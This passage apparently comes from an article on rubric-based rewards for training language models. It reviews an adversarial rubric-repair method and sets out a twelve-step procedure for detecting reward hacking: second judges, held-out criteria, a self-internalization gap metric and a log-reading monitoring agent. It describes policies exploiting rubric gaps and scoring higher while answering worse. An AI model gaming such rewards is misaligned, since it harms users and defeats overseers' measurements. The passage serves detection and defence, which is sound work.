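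The repair works better when the attacker writes an actual bad answer than when it only describes possible defects. With descriptions alone, the rubrics picked the better answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the full method and 70.1% with no repair. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

Yang and colleagues also trained three policies with these rubrics and with those of four other methods. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. On BiGGen Bench, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1 with RubricArmor, 71.6 with the next-best rubrics and 68.1 before training. The gains remained after adjustment for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence of less exploitation. The method can still fail unnoticed, because any defect that the quality judge misses stays in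 the rubric.

### A test procedure

Before training, the designer of the water task should look for weaknesses in the score:

1. **Edit existing plans and watch the reward.** Deleting the pumping limit, for example, should lower it. Yu and colleagues also test their reward with answers that avoid the question, answers that are fluent but off-topic, and answers that are plausible but wrong.

2. **Write the worst plan that still passes.** *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write the weakest plausible answer that satisfies every criterion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) has an attacker maximize the score regardless of honesty, then has an independent check look for violations. The quality of such answers is itself a useful measure. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a judge rates them from 0 to 10, and a low rating means that the rubric has serious gaps.

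3. **Estimate exposure.** The designer samples plans from the policy and counts how often each known trick appears and how often the judge credits it.

4. **Set aside criteria that training will never use.** Experts should write two such sets, one for monitoring the run and one for the final test. If the designer uses a set to decide when to stop, scores on that set will look slightly too good.

During training, the checks need a fixed set of prompts and the full rubric:

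5. **Have a second judge score the same answers.** It should be stronger and from another model family. If training uses 2,048 judgments per step, as Bhattarai and colleagues' did, then 300 extra judgments every 25 steps add only 0.6%. If each one costs 20 times as much, they still add only about 12% to the judging bill.

6. **Score the monitoring set of held-out criteria.** A second judge with the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. These checks should start early. In medical runs with a weighted sum, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the score on physicians' held-out criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

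7. **Track the self-internalization gap.** Mahmoud and colleagues developed this measure, which needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and calculate how probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric:

   gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

Both terms are per-token averages. If they are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy writes more like it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. Under the strong medical judge, however, the gap kept improving even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the untrained model. The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but it can't show that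 the rubric is incomplete.

8. **Compare early and late answers.** Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, looks for habits that have spread and searches for the step where they began. Over six CHERRL runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

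The designer should stop the run if the training reward keeps rising while the second judge's score or the score on the held-out criteria falls at two checks in a row, and should keep the model saved before the score began to fall. A constant difference between the judges is not a reason to stop, because one may be more lenient. A single small dip is not a reason either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run, the HealthBench score fell by only 0.002 between steps 200 and 250, but by another 0.009 by step 300.

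After training, the designer compares the saved model with the untrained one:

9. **Score both on the final set of held-out criteria.** The judge should not come from the training judge's family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family understated the damage.

10. **Compare their answers without a rubric.** More than one judge should do this, in both orders, because the results can differ enormously. When two judges compared science answers from a model trained with a weighted sum and from the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%.

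11. **Ask human readers.** An engineer, a farmer and a resident should each read plans without knowing which model wrote them.

12. **Report every criterion separately.** Suppose the average scores change like this:

| | Effectiveness | Originality | Freedom from side effects | Impact on stakeholders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| After training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

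The average rose mostly because the plans are more original, but they also do more damage. A council that saw only the last column would have no reason to ask about the stream.
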